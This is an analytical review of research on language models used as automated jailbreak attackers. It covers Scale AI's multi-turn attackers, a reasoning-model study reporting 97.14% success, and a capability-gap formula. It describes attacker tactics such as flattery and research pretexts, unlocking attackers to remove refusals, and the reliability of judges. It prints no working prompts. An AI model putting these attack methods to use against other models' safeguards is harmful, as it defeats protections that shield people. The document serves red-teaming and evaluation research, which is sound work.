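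Differences between attackers are clearer on a harder target. In the first version of the paper, Scale AI also tested RR, a small Llama model fine-tuned for extra safety. Gemini 1.5 Pro came much closer to the human testers on GPT-4o than on RR. The best algorithmic attack, which searches mechanically for a working input, also did better than Gemini on RR.

Three other attacks also had higher published scores against Claude 3.5 Sonnet than o3's 60.5%. The first version of the paper lists 91.2% for Bijection, which teaches the target an invented code, 78.0% for Best-of-N, which tries a huge number of random variations, and 66.5% for ActorAttack, another multi-turn attack run by language models. Kritz and colleagues said in their announcement that algorithmic methods beat their attackers on well-defended models but need access to the model's internal workings. Such access can't explain these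 results, because Claude 3.5 Sonnet is a closed model and all three attacks work through ordinary messages.

The ranking is rough because the group took these figures from earlier papers and didn't rerun the attacks. Some figures cover only 159 of the 200 requests, apparently including those for Bijection and Best-of-N, since their percentages correspond to whole numbers out of 159. The ActorAttack paper first came out shortly before the October Sonnet, so its figure may be for the June version. *Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) warns about this kind of comparison, citing two attacks with published rates of 82.2% and 88.0% that were measured on different requests and different targets. The difference between o3 and ActorAttack is about as small and might disappear in a test under equal conditions, though the 30-point gap to Bijection probably wouldn't.

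### Are models becoming more vulnerable to themselves?

The revised paper's claim about growing vulnerability is based on self-attack rates, in which the attacker and target are copies of the same model. Kritz and colleagues compared successive models from three developers on 50 requests, without human strategies. They report that over twelve months the rate rose by 28% for Claude models and by 66% for both Gemini and OpenAI models.

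They don't state whether these are percentage points or relative increases, but percentage points are more likely. The difference is large. From a start of 10%, a rise of 66 percentage points ends at 76%, while a relative rise of 66% ends at 16.6%. The test had 50 requests, so each success is worth two points, and rises of 28 and 66 points would be 14 and 33 more requests. If the increases were relative, the only pair of whole numbers up to 50 that rounds to 66% is a rise from 29 requests to 48, and Gemini and OpenAI would both need to have risen by exactly that much. (A rise of exactly two thirds would also fit if the group had cut 66.7% to 66%.)

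If so, the increases are too big to be chance, even with 50 requests, and the Gemini and OpenAI models must have started at 34% or less. That is odd for Gemini, because Gemini 1.5 Pro had jailbroken a copy of itself on 91% of requests when given human strategies. If that model is the starting point, its safeguards were weak from the beginning, and its low early rate would mean that it couldn't yet find the weakness without those strategies. If the group had measured the trend with the strategies included, the rate could have risen by at most nine points.

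OpenAI's early rate has a similar explanation if the series starts with GPT-4o, the company's main model a year earlier. GPT-4o was an easy target for other attackers but a poor attacker itself. A newer OpenAI model that was better at attacking would raise the self-attack rate sharply, even if its safeguards were no weaker than GPT-4o's.

A self-attack rate can't separate these causes, because the attacker and the target change together. In the invented example below, the self-attack rate rises from 20% to 86% in every column, for three different reasons.

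| | Attacker improves, safeguards unchanged | Attacker unchanged, safeguards weaken | Safeguards improve, attacker improves more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model attacks itself | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Old model attacks new model | 20% | 86% | 8% |
| New model attacks old model | 86% | 20% | 97% |
| New model attacks itself | 86% | 86% | 86% |

The self-attack rates in the first and last rows are the same in every column, so the cases differ only in the middle rows. In the last column, the developer has made real progress, but the self-attack rate rises as much as it does when safeguards weaken.

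Write A(i, j) for the success rate of attacker i against target j. The change in the self-attack rate then splits into two parts:

A(new, new) − A(old, old) = [A(new, old) − A(old, old)] + [A(new, new) − A(new, old)]

Only the attacker changes in the first bracket, and only the target changes in the second. The first bracket also includes any change in the attacker's willingness to attack, such as the one between the June and October versions of Sonnet 3.5. Separating that change from a gain in skill would require counting refusals.

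The first version of the paper contains a full set of such figures, though for two developers' models rather than for old and new ones. Gemini 1.5 Pro attacked itself with 91% success and Sonnet 3.5 with 14.5%, a difference of 76.5 points. Replacing Gemini with Sonnet lowers the success rate by 9.5 points when Sonnet is the attacker, whichever model is the target, and by 67 points when Sonnet is the target, whichever model is the attacker. Almost all of the difference between the two self-attack rates therefore came from Sonnet's safeguards.

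The group's results against Sonnet 3.5 give an estimate of how much attackers contributed to the trend over time. With the target held roughly constant, the best attacker's success rate rose from 24% to 60.5% between the two versions of the paper, so attackers did get much better. Running an old attacker, such as Gemini 1.5 Pro, against each developer's older and newer models, with the same judges and number of cycles, would show whether safeguards also improved.

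The self-attack rate is still the right way to estimate what someone could do with access to only one model, and by that measure the models from all three developers became easier to exploit. Someone who can choose between models would use the strongest attacker that doesn't refuse, so the risk they pose depends on how well the target's safeguards work against that attacker.

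## The Stuttgart and Alicante experiment: reasoning models given one instruction

In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) gave four reasoning models the same plain written instructions, without the carefully built conversation that Scale AI needed to get its attacker models to comply. They let each model talk to nine targets without further help and reported an overall success rate of 97.14%.

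Hagendorff works at the University of Stuttgart, and Derner and Oliver at ELLIS Alicante, a research institute in Spain. Their paper appeared in *Nature Communications* in February 2026. Its main results match those in the August preprint, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025). For the published version they added an attacker that isn't a reasoning model, a comparison of the judges' ratings with human ratings, and a test of one defence.

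### Ten turns and one set of instructions

The attackers were DeepSeek-R1, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 3 Mini and Alibaba's Qwen3 235B. The targets came from seven developers and included reasoning and non-reasoning models. Gemini 2.5 Flash was both an attacker and a target.

Grok 3 wrote the 70 harmful requests, and the researchers checked them by hand. The requests fall into seven categories, including cybercrime, weapons and self-harm. The researchers decided against using AdvBench, the collection used to test PAIR, because too many of its requests were redundant or made no sense.

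Each conversation ran as follows:

1. The attacker received its instructions, which contained one of the 70 requests as the goal. They also explained that it would have several turns, advised it on handling refusals and suggested persuasive strategies.
2. The conversation opened with a neutral greeting, and the target replied.
3. The attacker and the target then talked for ten turns. The target could see the whole conversation but not the attacker's instructions or its private reasoning.
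4. Three judge models (GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3) scored every answer from the target for harm, from 0 to 5.

Only a score of 5 counted as a jailbreak, and the group reserved it for detailed guidance that a layperson could follow. This is much stricter than HarmBench's rule, which requires only a clear attempt at the task. The attacker also had only one conversation with each target, compared with up to 90 in Scale AI's experiment, and got no verdict from a judge to learn from.

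The attackers' single instruction was long, and the group refined it through extensive pretesting. They share the full text only on request. When they told an attacker only to jailbreak the target, it didn't seem able to succeed. The attackers mostly used the strategies they had been given and showed little creativity. Flattery and rapport-building appeared in 84.75% of their messages, and an educational or research pretext in 68.56%.

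This weakens the claim that reasoning models turn jailbreaking into an inexpensive activity for non-experts. A non-expert who had the instructions could run the attack, but someone with experience had to write them first. That human contribution is smaller than in Scale AI's experiment, and anyone can reuse the instructions at almost no cost.

### What the 97.14% counts

The 97.14% is 68 of the 70 requests. Each of the four attackers tried each request on each of the nine targets, which makes 36 conversations and 360 answers per request. A request counts if any of those answers got the top score.

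If each conversation had an independent 9.4% chance of success, 36 conversations per request would be enough to break about 97% of the requests.

The results for each attacker are pooled too, over the nine targets:

| Attacker | Requests broken on at least one target | Average harm score | Refusals by targets, out of 6,300 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 63 of 70 (90%) | 1.845 | 1,236 |
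| Grok 3 Mini | 61 of 70 (87.14%) | 2.192 | 1,014 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) | 1.704 | 801 |
| Qwen3 235B | 9 of 70 (12.86%) | 0.55 | 2,003 |

DeepSeek-R1 leads Grok 3 Mini by two requests, which is too few to rank them. The results for each target are pooled over the four attackers:

| Target | Requests on which at least one attacker succeeded |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 of 70 (90%) |
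| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 of 70 (71.43%) |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 of 70 (71.43%) |
| GPT-4o | 43 of 70 (61.43%) |
| o4-mini | 24 of 70 (34.29%) |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 of 70 (32.86%) |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 of 70 (2.86%) |

The other two targets, Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, rank no higher than the pair at 50. No single model complied with 97% of the requests, and the most resistant model complied with two of them.

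These figures also imply that between 10% and about 45% of the experiment's 2,520 conversations (70 × 4 × 9) succeeded. The table's entries add up to 255 cases, each with at least one successful conversation, which gives the lower limit. The upper limit adds 50 requests each for Grok 3 and Llama 4 Maverick, for a total of 355 cases. It assumes that all three stronger attackers succeeded in every case and that Qwen3 235B succeeded with its nine requests on all nine targets, which would make 1,146 successful conversations.

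The strict threshold, by contrast, lowers the success rate, because only a 5 counts as a jailbreak. DeepSeek-R1's average maximum harm score, apparently the highest score in each conversation averaged over all conversations, was 4.019. A typical conversation with DeepSeek-R1 therefore produced quite a harmful answer, though often one that scored just below 5. If a 4 had also counted, the success rate per conversation would have been higher, perhaps much higher.

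Hagendorff and colleagues define their measure openly and decline to compare it with other papers' success rates. They also report harm scores for each turn, which is more than most groups do. *SoK* (2026), a survey of jailbreak research, found that 20 of 28 earlier benchmarks, frameworks and surveys evaluated attacks by success rate alone. But Hagendorff and colleagues' abstract gives 97.14% as the success rate "across all model combinations", which a reader could easily mistake for an average.

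### Attackers that stopped, persisted or gave themselves away

DeepSeek-R1 usually stopped looking for more harmful material once it had succeeded. Sometimes it recognised the jailbreak, cited ethical or safety constraints and withdrew. At other times it spent the remaining turns summarising what the target had said. Gemini 2.5 Flash also tended to stop after one success, often thanking the target and asking nothing further.

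After a target started to produce harmful content, Grok 3 Mini went on to ask for deeper explanations, practical applications and fuller guidance, so the harm scores stayed high or continued to rise. This explains how it could have the highest average harm score while succeeding on slightly fewer requests than DeepSeek-R1.

An attacker that withdraws after succeeding lowers its average harm score but still counts as successful, because one top-scoring answer is enough. If it withdraws before getting that answer, it can lose the success too. Gemini 2.5 Flash often seems to have stopped at an answer that scored below 5, and the researchers say that withdrawing early typically kept it from reaching the maximum score. Its 71.43% success rate therefore probably understates what it could have achieved. It also provoked the fewest refusals of the four attackers, so the targets weren't what was stopping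 it.

Qwen3 235B failed in a different way. It often told the target which questions it planned to ask, or explained its strategy, despite instructions not to. The targets then recognised the attempt and refused. It also confused its role and tried to prevent jailbreaks instead of carrying them out.

Qwen3 235B's score of 12.86% is therefore poor evidence of how well Qwen models can attack. Smaller Qwen-3 models did much better in the George Mason and Amazon experiment, perhaps partly because the software there kept the attacker's plan in a separate field from its message, so the target didn't see it. Qwen3 235B might have done much better in the Stuttgart and Alicante experiment with a similar arrangement. Its role confusion is harder to explain. It could have misunderstood its role, or safety training could have made it favour the defender's side without openly refusing.

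### DeepSeek-R1 in two experiments

DeepSeek-R1 succeeded on more harmful requests than any other attacker in this experiment, but Kritz and colleagues could not use it in Scale AI's experiment. Its reasoning text showed that it took the conversation meant to persuade it as a request to carry out the harmful task itself, so it refused. They thought it might need a different conversation, but didn't look for one because they already had enough attackers.

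Hagendorff and colleagues stated the role directly in the attacker's system prompt, and DeepSeek-R1 understood it. Whether a model will attack therefore depends partly on how researchers instruct it.

*DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) gives further evidence that the model can write jailbreaks. Researchers showed it four existing jailbreaks and had it produce new ones, which raised the attack success rate by 42.5 percentage points against DeepSeek-R1 itself, 62.5 against Llama-3.1-8B and 72.5 against Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model. The researchers credited R1's reasoning abilities, but they did not compare it with a non-reasoning attacker in this part of the study.

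The results of the two experiments also seem to conflict on how much practice an attacker needs. Kritz and colleagues found that none of their attackers produced a useful attack on GPT-4o in its first conversation. In the later experiment, each attacker had only one conversation with GPT-4o per request, and between them they succeeded on 43 requests. The later experiment's ten turns may have given attackers more room to learn within a conversation than the three to six that Kritz and colleagues generally used, but this is only a guess, because the requests, judges and attackers also differed. Going beyond ten turns might not have helped. Hagendorff and colleagues assume in one place that longer conversations could raise the success rate, but report in another that longer settings did not.

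### Was it the reasoning?

In one control experiment, the group put the 70 requests directly to the targets. The average harm score across targets was below 0.5, compared with 1.845 when DeepSeek-R1 attacked them. The weakest target, DeepSeek-V3, gave answers with the top harm score to only three requests.

Success counts exaggerate this difference, because the control allowed one answer per request while the attackers together drew 40 from each target. If every request had a 3-in-70 chance of success on each attempt, 40 independent attempts would succeed at least once on about 83% of requests, not far below DeepSeek-V3's 90%. The true figure would surely be much lower, because the three requests DeepSeek-V3 answered in the control were probably the mildest, and a target with its randomness switched off mostly repeats itself. Extra attempts don't raise the average harm scores, which leave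 little doubt that the conversations made the targets more compliant.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry consortium, avoids the problem by measuring the share of individual answers that violate the rules, with and without the attack. By a per-answer count, the attackers in the Stuttgart and Alicante experiment reached the top score in 7.89% of answers about cybercrime and 2.31% of those about drugs, the highest and lowest of the seven categories. The true shares may be double, because the preprint's error margins are consistent with a total of twice as many messages as the targets wrote. A per-answer rate understates the success of a multi-turn attack, whose opening messages are harmless by design, but it is a useful corrective to the 97.14% figure.

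The direct requests were a control with no attacker, so they show that the conversation mattered but not whether the attacker's reasoning did. The preprint had no further control, so its claims about reasoning were untested.

For the published version, the group gave the same instructions to a non-reasoning attacker, DeepSeek-V3. They chose it because its weak safety training made it unlikely to refuse. On a random subset of the requests, the average harm score was 0.885, and only four of 900 answers got a 5. The group concluded that advanced reasoning is essential for a high success rate.

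DeepSeek-V3 suits this comparison because DeepSeek made R1 by training the base version of V3 to reason. The difference between them also looks real. V3's 900 answers came from 90 conversations, and it succeeded in at most four of those, or 4.4%. R1 had 630 conversations and must have succeeded in at least 63, or 10%, and probably in many more.

Still, calling reasoning "essential" is too strong. Qwen3 235B is a reasoning model, but its average harm score of 0.55 was lower than V3's, so reasoning wasn't enough to make a good attacker. One weak non-reasoning model is also too little evidence that reasoning is necessary. In Scale AI's experiment, two non-reasoning models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, each got GPT-4o to comply with over 90% of the requests.

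The instructions may also have favoured the reasoning models, because the group had refined them for those models and then gave them to V3 unchanged. A reasoning model also has a private place to plan, while V3 could plan only in messages that the target would read. Giving V3 a private planning stage, as Scale AI did for all its attackers, would show whether R1's advantage came from its training or just from being able to plan privately.

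*Jailbreak-R1* (2025) reports a more direct test, which compared the same model with and without thinking. Instructing the model to think before writing the attack didn't improve the results, but thinking helped considerably after researchers fine-tuned the model on examples of attacks with the thinking written out. This fits the idea that training matters more than the chance to think, though the test covered only one model.

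The evidence suggests that reasoning training lets some models run an attack with very little supporting software. Models without that training can also attack well when the software supplies the planning stage, the strategies and dozens of retries.

### The alignment regression claim

Hagendorff and colleagues call their results an "alignment regression". In the preprint, they warned that each new generation of reasoning models could erode the safety of earlier, non-reasoning ones. In the published version, they no longer limit the warning to non-reasoning models and refer instead to earlier, less capable ones. They also describe a feedback loop in which models that reason better become better at undermining the alignment of others.

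"Regression" is a slightly misleading word for this, because a stronger attacker makes a target's unchanged safeguards less adequate without making the target less aligned. The claim is still important if true, because a developer can't easily withdraw an open model whose safeguards have become too weak.

The experiment includes only one generation of attackers, so it can't establish such a trend. Scale AI's results against Claude 3.5 Sonnet come closer to establishing one because they include both older and newer attackers.

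A target's resistance seems to depend more on its developer than on its release date. Llama 3.1 70B, from July 2024, resisted better than Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 30B, both from 2025, but Claude 4 Sonnet, also from 2025, resisted far better than all three.

A target's ability to reason doesn't reliably predict its resistance either. The reasoning model o4-mini was fairly resistant, while Gemini 2.5 Flash was not. *Replicating TEMPEST at Scale* (2025) reviews similarly mixed findings from other groups. In one study, attacks succeeded slightly less often on DeepSeek-R1 than on its non-reasoning counterpart (34.94% compared with 39.14%). In another, reasoning models were consistently safer with their thinking mode off. The review suggests that the findings might conflict because the studies in which reasoning made models less safe often used attacks that exploit the reasoning itself.

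Claude 4 Sonnet is the best evidence against a general regression. Four attackers of roughly its own generation succeeded on only two requests, and it refused in about half of all its answers. But one of the four barely functioned, and none came from OpenAI or Anthropic. Each attacker had only one conversation per request, and an answer had to score 5 to count as a success. A stronger attacker with more attempts could well have done better, as o3 did against Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

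The group's test of a defence also suggests that the targets could be made more resistant with little effort. They appended a fixed reminder to every message the target received, telling it to refuse firmly if any earlier message had asked for or worked towards something harmful. When they ran DeepSeek-R1 against the nine targets on ten of the requests, only five of 900 messages produced an answer with the top harm score, and the average maximum harm score fell from 4.019 to 2.552.

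This is encouraging, but the comparison is between results on ten requests and results on the full 70. The group also didn't adapt the attacker to the defence or measure how often the reminder makes a target refuse harmless questions. A user who asks something borderline and then moves on to an innocent topic might keep getting refusals. The group also calls on developers to stop models from acting as attackers.

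### How reliable were the judges?

The headline rate depends on where the judges draw the line between a 4 and a 5. The group measured the judges' agreement in two ways, and the results look quite different. The intraclass correlation, which treats the scores as amounts, averaged 0.883 out of a possible 1. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on categories, averaged only 0.516. Kappa is

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

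where p_o is the share of cases in which two judges agree and p_e the share expected by chance. If they would agree on half the cases by chance, a kappa of 0.516 means that they actually agree on about 76%.

If one judge gives a 4 and another a 5, the correlation drops very little because the scores are close, but ordinary kappa counts them as a full disagreement. Kappa is the more relevant measure here because only a 5 counts as a jailbreak, and a kappa of 0.516 indicates only moderate agreement.

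This doesn't necessarily make the success rate too high. The paper reports the average of the three judges' scores, so a top score presumably requires a 5 from all three. If so, one strict judge is enough to keep an attempt from counting as a success. But there were 360 chances per request for all three to make the same mistake.

The preprint included no human check of the judges' scores. For the published version, the three researchers scored 100 randomly chosen answers, and their average scores correlated closely with the judges' (0.925). This is good evidence that the judges can distinguish harmless answers from harmful ones. But top scores were rare, so the sample probably included no more than about ten, too few to test whether the judges can reliably distinguish a 4 from a 5.

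The judges could also make different mistakes on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets each comply half the time and the judge is right about 80% of the answers from each. The judge's results still put one target's compliance at 60% and the other's at 46%, because it makes more false alarms than misses on the first and more misses than false alarms on the second. In the Stuttgart and Alicante experiment, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 judged answers from copies of themselves. A bias as large as the one in the example could change the order of targets with similar scores, but it couldn't explain the gap between DeepSeek-V3's 63 requests and Claude 4 Sonnet's two.

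### Were the harmful answers correct?

A top score means that an answer reads like usable guidance, but the guidance may not work. Hagendorff and colleagues checked some answers by hand but couldn't check them all, and they say that some may contain hallucinations (confident false statements). They also concede that judging whether an answer could be carried out remains highly subjective.

This matters because judges differ widely in what they count as success. *JailMeter* (2026) compared eight evaluation methods on the same set of answers, counting an answer as a success only if the answer showed an understanding of the malicious intent and addressed it completely. By that standard, only about 53% of the answers accepted by a method from HarmBench were real successes. StrongREJECT, another well-known method, identified only about a quarter of the real successes.

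Wu, Wadhwa and colleagues (2026), in *Validity-Aware Jailbreak Evaluation for Large Language Models*, went further and tried to check whether the content was true. Their system, SEAV, splits an answer into steps and looks up each one on the web. It then identifies which steps depend on others, checks that their order is workable, and scores the whole answer from 0 to 1 on how far someone could follow it. Any score above 0.25 counts as a jailbreak.

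They applied SEAV to answers that four public datasets had already labelled as successful jailbreaks:

| Dataset | Labelled successes checked | Rejected by SEAV |
|---|---|---|
| JailbreakBench | 51 | 26 (51.0%) |
| WildGuardMix | 49 | 17 (34.7%) |
| GPTFuzz | 68 | 15 (22.1%) |
| JailbreakQR | 77 | 0 |

Most of the rejected answers contained false claims or incoherent procedures. These rejections are disagreements between SEAV and the original labels, and nobody independently determined which was right. SEAV also wrongly accepts some answers. Wu and colleagues tested it on 154 harmful-looking but deliberately false answers that models had given instead of refusing. SEAV accepted 42.2% of them, while the five other methods they tried accepted between 57.1% and 95.5%. It can also accept instructions that are correct but too vague to use.

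In experiments like this one, a target that has learned to give plausible but deliberately false answers would seem thoroughly jailbroken to a judge that reads only the text, even though it had revealed nothing useful. Jailbreaks may also make honest answers worse. Wu and colleagues cite a study of this "jailbreak tax" by Nikolić and colleagues, in which accuracy on mathematics problems fell by up to 92% after some jailbreaks.

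An estimate of how much an attacker gains should exclude wrong answers, but a test that only checks whether refusals hold should count them, as HarmBench's rule does. Wu and colleagues accept this, and suggest counting any answer other than a refusal as a failure for the most dangerous requests, such as those about biological weapons.

Nobody has applied SEAV to the Stuttgart and Alicante conversations. It would need some adaptation, because it assesses one answer at a time and a ten-turn attack can gather useful material across several answers. A rough calculation shows which results invalid answers would affect most. Suppose that half of the top-scoring answers were invalid, independently of each other. A request with five top-scoring answers would still have at least one valid answer about 97% of the time, while a request with only one would have none half the time. The pooled rate of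 97.14% might therefore fall very little, because many requests probably had several top-scoring answers among the 360. The low rates, such as Qwen3 235B's nine requests as an attacker and Claude 4 Sonnet's two as a target, could fall by up to half.

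## The capability-gap study: 600 pairs of attackers and targets

Scale AI and the Stuttgart and Alicante group each tested a handful of attackers, too few to work out how an attack's success depends on the strength of the two models. Panfilov and colleagues measured this directly by pairing 22 attackers with 29 targets. They wanted to predict the attack success rate from the capability gap alone, meaning the difference between the attacker's and the target's scores on a general benchmark.

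The group first posted the paper in May 2025, with more than 500 pairs, and revised it in February 2026 for publication at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. The 22 attackers and 29 targets make 638 possible pairs. For each pair, the group ran four attack methods, in all of which a language model writes messages much as a human tester would. The attacker had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 HarmBench requests, and the group kept the result of the most successful method.

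### Why the attackers had to be willing

The group unlocked all 22 attackers to remove their refusals. In the formula ASR = (1 − r − e) · s, unlocking brings the share of open refusals (r) close to zero and probably eliminates most of the empty attacks (e) as well. The attack success rate (ASR) is then roughly s, the attacker's success rate when it neither refuses nor produces an empty attack.

Without this step, refusals could have hidden the trend the group was looking for. Developers of capable models tend to put a lot of work into refusal training, so the strongest attackers may also be the most likely to refuse. A plot of success against capability could then look flat, or even slope downwards, even though attacking skill rose with capability.

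*Scaling Patterns in Adversarial Alignment* (2025) reports on 6,000 exchanges between attackers and targets of different sizes. The researchers had to set aside 1,316 of them (22%) because the attacker refused. In the rest, the average harm of the answers rose with the ratio of the attacker's size to the target's. The correlation was 0.51, so the size ratio accounted for about a quarter of the variation between pairs. The attacker's refusal rate predicted harm much better, with a correlation of −0.93.

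Part of that second correlation may be automatic, if the average includes refused runs and counts them as harmless. The researchers report that the differences in how much harm varied between models persisted when they excluded refusals, and take this as a sign that refusals were the main source of the variation. If anything, it suggests the opposite, because a pattern caused by open refusals should weaken when they are removed. Empty attacks could explain the result, since a filter for open refusals would leave them in. Unlocking addresses both open refusals and empty attacks before the experiment starts, so there is less to filter out afterwards.

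The further training that makes an attacker willing might also improve it, for example by showing it what harmful answers look like, or might damage some skills more than others. The group used the unlocked models' own benchmark scores, which accounts for some of this, but academic questions wouldn't pick up every change that matters for jailbreaking.

### The formula

The benchmark is MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in 14 subjects, including physics, law and psychology, with up to ten options per question. A score of 0.62 means the model answered 62% of the questions correctly, and guessing would give about 0.10.

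The group doesn't subtract one score from the other directly. It first converts each to a logit, the logarithm of the odds:

logit(p) = ln(p / (1 − p))

The capability gap is then

δ = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

and the predicted success rate follows from

logit(ASR) = kδ + b

The logit stretches the scale near the top, where each further point is harder to gain. Going from 0.50 to 0.60 adds 0.41 to the logit, while going from 0.85 to 0.90 adds 0.46 with half as many points. Applying the logit to the success rate also keeps every prediction between 0 and 100%.

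The slope k measures how quickly success changes with the gap, and b sets the success rate when the two models are equal. The group fitted the line for each target separately. The median values were k = 1.73 and b = −0.79, which give these predictions:

1. **Equal scores:** The gap is zero, so logit(ASR) = −0.79 and the predicted success rate is about 31%.
2. **Attacker at 0.62, target at 0.85:** The logits are 0.49 and 1.73 (it is a coincidence that the second equals k), so δ is about −1.25. Then logit(ASR) = −2.94, or about 5%.
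3. **Attacker at 0.85, target at 0.62:** Now δ is about +1.25 and logit(ASR) = 1.36, or about 80%.

Under the formula, doubling an attacker's odds of answering an exam question correctly multiplies its odds of a successful jailbreak by 2^1.73, or about 3.3. Doubling the target's odds of a correct answer instead divides the attacker's odds of success by the same factor.

Because b is negative, a typical target has an advantage over an attacker of equal capability. To succeed on half the requests, the attacker needs odds about 1.6 times the target's. It would need a score of about 0.72 against a target at 0.62, and about 0.90 against a target at 0.85.

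On the median line, attack success falls from 52% to 31% as the capability gap shrinks from +0.5 logits to zero, and then to 16% as the gap reaches −0.5. Panfilov and colleagues write that success drops sharply once the target's capability exceeds the attacker's, but the line has no special drop at that point, and it falls by more percentage points while the attacker is still ahead. Their description fits better in relative terms, since the success rate roughly halves as the attacker goes from equal capability to half a logit behind.

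Individual results scatter around the line, partly because each is based on only 50 requests. A rate of 5% is two or three successes, so two more would nearly double it and two fewer would bring it close to zero. The logit of 0% is undefined, so anyone fitting such a line has to adjust or leave out the pairs in which the attacker never succeeded. That choice most affects predictions for weak attackers against strong targets.

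### When both sides improve

The table gives the formula's predictions for models at three levels of capability.

| | Target at 0.40 | Target at 0.62 | Target at 0.85 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker at 0.40 | 31% | 9% | 1% |
| Attacker at 0.62 | 68% | 31% | 5% |
| Attacker at 0.85 | 95% | 80% | 31% |

The predicted success rate is 31% whenever attacker and target have the same score, however capable they are. More generally, the prediction doesn't change if both models advance by the same amount on the logit scale, because δ stays the same. For example, an attacker at 0.50 has a predicted success rate of 9% against a target at 0.70. If both double their odds, they reach about 0.67 and 0.82. The difference shrinks from 20 points to 16, but the prediction is still 9%.

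On this account, general progress in AI favours neither attackers nor targets. An attacker gains only if it improves faster than the targets it faces, or if the targets stay in use while it improves. The formula doesn't predict the rising self-attack rates that Scale AI reported, because the capability gap between a model and its copy is always zero.

As new targets came out, the success rate of an attacker that stayed at 0.40 would fall from 31% to 9% and then to 1%. This calculation assumes no improvement in safety training, since the formula uses the same k and b in every cell. Researchers who kept using the older uncensored attackers could have seen a similar fall.

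Real results from that period don't follow the median line closely, though. The formula gives any attacker weaker than its target a success rate below 31%. In the original test of PAIR, Vicuna jailbroke GPT-4, a much stronger model, on 62% of requests. The requests, judge and number of attempts were different, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that GPT-4's safeguards in 2023 were weaker for its capability than those of the typical target in the later study. If so, developers made progress that a formula with a single b leaves out.

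### Does capability protect a target?

The two halves of the capability gap rest on different kinds of evidence. For a single target, the formula can be rewritten as

logit(ASR) = k · logit(attacker's score) + [b − k · logit(target's score)]

The part in brackets is a single number for each target, so the slope k comes entirely from comparing different attackers on the same target, with the safeguards held fixed and refusals removed. The finding that more capable models are better attackers is therefore quite solid.

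The finding about targets is weaker. It depends on b being similar across targets, so that their lines roughly coincide when plotted against the gap. If a target's capability made no difference, b would have to be higher for more capable targets to cancel out the effect of their scores. But even if b is the same for most targets, something other than capability may protect them. The more capable targets are usually newer, and their developers have had more time and more published attacks to learn from. Targets with higher MMLU-Pro scores would then also have better safety training, and the formula would include the effect of that training in the effect of capability.

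Early Llama models resisted jailbreaks far more often than their low capability predicts. For an attacker at 0.62 and a target at 0.30, the median line predicts an 82% success rate. If the actual rate were only 20% (an invented figure), the target would have to score about 0.70 instead of 0.30 for capability alone to explain it. Heavy refusal training can evidently make up for a lot of missing capability, though it may also make models refuse harmless prompts, as Llama-2 often did.

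Scale AI's results include a similar case among stronger models. Gemini 1.5 Pro jailbroke GPT-4o on 93% of requests and Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 24%. With k = 1.73, capability alone would explain this gap only if Sonnet's odds on MMLU-Pro were almost nine times GPT-4o's. If GPT-4o scored 0.70, Sonnet would have to score 0.95. These were rival models from about the same period, so most of the gap must come from something else, and safety training is the obvious candidate.

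The formula is therefore better for comparing attackers on one target than for comparing targets. A developer can't assume that its next model will be safer just because it is more capable. The 31% figure for equally capable models also depends on the number of attempts, the requests and the judge, so it doesn't apply to any particular pair.

An analysis that included each target's release date and developer alongside its MMLU-Pro score would help separate the effect of capability from that of safety training. A better test would give models of several sizes from one family the same safety training and attack them all with the same unlocked attackers. If the larger models still resisted better, capability would be the likely reason.

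### Social science and persuasion

An attacker's success correlated more strongly with its MMLU-Pro scores in the social sciences than with its scores in STEM subjects. Panfilov and colleagues link this to persuasion, and recommend that developers measure and control their models' persuasive and manipulative abilities to make the models less effective as attackers.

The idea is plausible because an attacker has to guess why the target refused and find a framing it will accept, which is closer to psychology than to chemistry. The attackers in the Stuttgart and Alicante experiment also relied heavily on flattery and rapport, though their instructions had suggested persuasive strategies.

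However, exam questions about social science don't test persuasion. A model can know what psychologists have written about trust and still be poor at gaining it. A generally better model also scores higher in nearly every subject, so the comparison depends on small differences between correlations, which are hard to measure with only 22 attackers. A correlation of 0.80, for example, would have a 95% confidence interval of about 0.57 to 0.91 if the attackers were independent, but they aren't quite, because models from the same family share much of their training.

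Extra training in mathematics could also explain why social science scores predict jailbreaking skill better than STEM scores do. STEM questions in MMLU-Pro often need several steps of calculation, and developers can raise those scores with such training. If it does little to improve how a model converses as an attacker, STEM scores would become a worse guide to jailbreaking skill, and social science scores would look better simply because nobody had trained for them specifically. Making a model less persuasive might then have little effect on its attacks. Researchers could test this by training one copy of a model on persuasion and another on mathematics, then comparing them as attackers.

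MMLU-Pro measures general capability, not practice at jailbreaking. Developers can train a model specifically to write jailbreaks, and that model may be a much better attacker than its MMLU-Pro score suggests.

### What a better judge adds

The group also varied the quality of the judge that gives the attacker feedback during the attack. A better judge helped identify which of the attacker's 25 attempts was most likely to work, but it didn't raise the share of requests for which at least one attempt succeeded.

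A hypothetical example shows how both can be true. Suppose an attacker finds at least one working prompt for 60% of requests. If a poor judge picks a working prompt for half of those requests, the selected prompts succeed on 30% of all requests. If a good judge does so for 90% of them, the selected prompts succeed on 54%. The best-of-25 rate is 60% with either judge, because it depends only on whether any of the 25 prompts works.

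If better feedback had helped the attackers write better prompts, the best-of-25 rate should have gone up too, so these attackers seem to have learned little from the judge's scores. They may still have learned from the target's replies, which they could also read. Scale AI's attackers may have learned more from their failures, but they were mostly stronger models and received written reasons along with the verdict. A score alone may be too little to learn from, or the unlocked models may have been too weak to use it.

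A malicious user who can recognise a useful answer doesn't need a good judge, because he can read the 25 answers himself. A user who can't tell a correct answer from a convincing one is more like a poor judge, so the best-of-25 rate overstates what he would get.

### The forecast for human testers

The formula predicts that an attacker of fixed capability will succeed less often as targets improve. Panfilov and colleagues apply this to people and forecast that human testers will succeed less often and may become ineffective against future models.

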